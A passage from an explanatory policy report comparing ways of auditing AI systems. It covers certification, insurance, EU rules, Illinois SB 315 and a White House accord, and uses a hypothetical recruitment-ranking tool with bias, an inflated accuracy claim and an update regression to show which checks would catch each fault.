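This structure is sensible, and large banks organise their own risk controls in much the same way. But the findings go to the board, and the text includes no commitment to report to the public. The agreement also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

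Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assurance, objects that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. The text does allow this, although she would profit from the stricter rules she recommends. She also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers, a point that serves her own interests less.

The same gap had appeared in July 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden White House that independent experts would carry out some of their security testing. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both documents, while Amazon and Microsoft signed only the earlier one (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023).

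### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | What the assessor can see | What the public can see | Who must or can take part | What follows failure | Cost to a small firm | Speed of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification | Usually the firm | Records, and the product under some schemes | Certificate, sometimes with scope | Firms that apply | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal | Audit fee and weeks of staff time | Yearly; quarterly tests under AIUC-1 |
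| Self-declaration | No outside assessor | Everything the firm knows | Whatever the firm publishes | Any firm | Possible action for deception | Very low | Immediate |
| Customer's own checks | The customer | What the contract allows, plus the customer's own installation | Usually nothing | Suppliers of demanding customers | Lost sale or contract | Many questionnaires | As often as the customer looks |
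| SOC 2 report | The firm | Controls and records over a period | Usually nothing | Firms that commission one | Listed exceptions or a qualified opinion | Similar to certification | Usually yearly |
| Insurance | The insurer | What the firm discloses, sometimes test results | Usually nothing | Firms that want cover | Higher premium, exclusion or refusal | The premium | Usually at yearly renewal |
| Research and ratings | Researchers choose themselves | Mostly what any user can see | Usually the full findings | Any product they can reach | Bad publicity | None | Irregular |
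| EU internal control | No outside assessor | Everything the firm knows | CE mark and database entry | Most listed high-risk systems | Fines or removal from sale | Documentation and staff time | After a substantial change |
| EU notified body | Usually the firm, from approved bodies | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | CE mark and database entry | Some biometric systems and regulated products | No CE mark; fines for selling anyway | High, though fees should reflect size | Periodic, and after a substantial change |
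| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Evidence of compliance | Framework and summaries | Large frontier developers | State enforcement | None; exempt | Yearly |
| Federal draft | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Framework and industry-wide findings | Large frontier developers | Corrective action; daily fines for breaking transparency rules | None; exempt | Every six months, with reports of changes in seven days |
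| Government testing | The government | Models, often before release | Varies; the US framework is secret | Developers that agree | Usually private advice | Little or no fee, but staff time | Often at each major release |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Nothing promised | Six signatories | No legal penalty | None unless it signs | Not specified |

Only three of the twelve arrangements let someone other than the company or its customers choose the assessor, and two of those usually publish little. The arrangements with the most access to AI systems mostly concern catastrophic risks at a few giant companies. An employer buying recruitment software has far fewer arrangements to choose from.

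### One recruitment tool with three faults

Suppose a company in Dublin with 60 employees sells software that ranks job applications. Employers in Germany and New York use it and interview the top quarter of applicants. The product has three problems. The software marks people down for gaps in their employment, which puts many mothers lower in the ranking. The company advertises that the software agrees with experienced recruiters 95 per cent of the time, but it measured this on the same applications it had trained the software on, and the true figure for new applications is 70 per cent. An update in March also made the software skip the right-hand side of any CV laid out in two columns.

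The biased ranking is hard for one employer to detect. If 100 men and 100 women apply, the software might select 30 men and 20 women. Even if the software treated both groups equally, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If 20 such employers combined their records, they would see that it had selected 600 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women, a gap that chance would almost never produce. So the software company, which may have every employer's records, and an auditor who can insist on seeing them are best placed to notice the bias.

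New York City's compulsory bias audit compares selection rates by sex, so it could reveal the disparity if the employer commissioned the audit. In the EU, the company must examine its data for bias but assesses its own compliance. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would probably ask whether the company had looked for bias, but might accept a poor analysis. A researcher outside the company could find the fault by sending pairs of invented applications that differed only in a two-year employment gap. Rejected applicants can also sue. In 2025 a federal court in California allowed Derek Mobley's age-discrimination claim over Workday's screening software to proceed as a collective action, though it had not decided whether the software discriminated.

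By contrast, a single employer could easily expose the false accuracy claim by asking its recruiters to judge 200 applications without seeing the software's answers. If the software were 95 per cent accurate, they should agree with it on about 190. They would actually agree on about 140, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance. A certifier that tested the software on fresh applications would find the same thing. The EU's rules also help, because the company must state the software's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives inspectors a specific figure to challenge.

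Even a true accuracy figure can mislead. If only 5 in 100 applicants deserve an interview, software that rejects everybody makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time. An accountant could confirm that figure, but it would still be useless, so whoever writes the requirements has to choose a better measure, such as the share of deserving applicants that the software selects.

Most of these checks would miss the update for months. A yearly audit would catch it after six months on average, and only if the auditor happened to test a two-column CV. The EU requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the company would probably regard a change to its CV reader as routine. The employer could catch it within days by watching for a sudden rise in applicants with very low scores. Better still, the company could keep 500 sample CVs in many layouts and compare the rankings before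 and after each update. A certification scheme could require the company to do this and submit the results.

The Illinois audits, the federal draft and the White House accord wouldn't catch any of the three faults, because the Dublin company doesn't develop frontier models. Even if it rented a model from a company that does, those audits would mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. So the most demanding audits in the table wouldn't help a mother whose application never reached a recruiter. Government testers would have little reason to look at the Dublin company either.

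### Do voluntary schemes lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that legislators can't require audits until somebody knows how to do them. They say voluntary schemes train auditors, expose bad requirements and show that companies can comply without going bankrupt. Illinois offers some support for this. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, and an Anthropic official said it formalised measures that leading laboratories already followed voluntarily, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. The Transparency Coalition also reports that state lawmakers are using the voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks as a starting point for binding standards.

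In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive presents the company's voluntary steps, such as giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as the start of a framework he wants governments to make law (Amodei, 2026). He also thinks responsible companies attract better staff, which pushes competitors to copy them. Anthropic would benefit from a law based on its existing practice, since complying would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. But that doesn't make the practice bad, and good practice often becomes compulsory this way.

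The opposing worry is that a voluntary promise makes a law seem unnecessary. In experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and asked what regulation they wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter laws in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The experiments concerned environmental policy and measured opinions rather than legislative votes. Still, an accord among most of the leading American AI developers is close to the case where the effect was strongest.

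Some historical evidence also supports the sceptics. More than 25 years after the FTC endorsed privacy seals such as TRUSTe's, the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. But lobbying, disputes over state powers and many other obstacles stood in the way, so the seals may have contributed very little to the lack of a law.

Either side could cite the White House accord. It includes the sentence "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it sets no date and leaves the matter to a president who has resisted new safety rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Pritzker signed the Illinois law partly because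 he thought Congress and the president were unwilling to act.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He modeled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate one another. FINRA can expel a stockbroker from the profession because federal law requires firms that deal with the public to join. Without such a law, an AI body could expel a developer only from its own membership.

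Voluntary schemes probably help prepare for regulation when they produce things legislators can use, such as published failure rates, tested methods and competent auditors. A promise that produces only private reports to company boards gives them much less. Legislators could reduce the risk of delay by setting a date, such as two years after a scheme begins, when outside audits become compulsory unless the scheme's published results show that they aren't needed.

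### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different faults. Suppose each of two audits misses 30 per cent of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, a fault has a 9 per cent chance of escaping both (0.3 × 0.3). If both audits rely on the same company records and therefore miss the same faults, the chance stays at 30 per cent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report overlap in this way, since both depend heavily on sampled records of how the company works. Adversarial tests or a customer's own monitoring can add evidence from outside the company's records.

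For the recruitment software, the most useful combination would start with the EU's legal duties, which are compulsory and require the company to keep evidence. A certifier could then test the ranking on new applications and on combined records from many employers, adding the outside check that internal control lacks. Each employer would watch for sudden changes after updates because, unlike the certifier, it sees the results every day. Researchers should be free to send invented applications and publish what they find, because only they, of these groups, can examine the product without anybody's permission.

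Insurance works well with certification for products that can cause large, obvious losses, because the insurer can demand a better audit and charge more if it doesn't get one. It adds much less for software that ranks applicants, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were ranked low and so seldom make a claim.

The combination also has to be affordable. If the Dublin company sells to 200 employers and pays £60,000 a year for certification and testing, the cost is £300 per customer. With five customers it would be £12,000 each, which could easily exceed the price of the software. A smaller company could begin with precise public claims, a fixed test before every update and one outside bias test that all its customers share, and delay certification until it has more customers.
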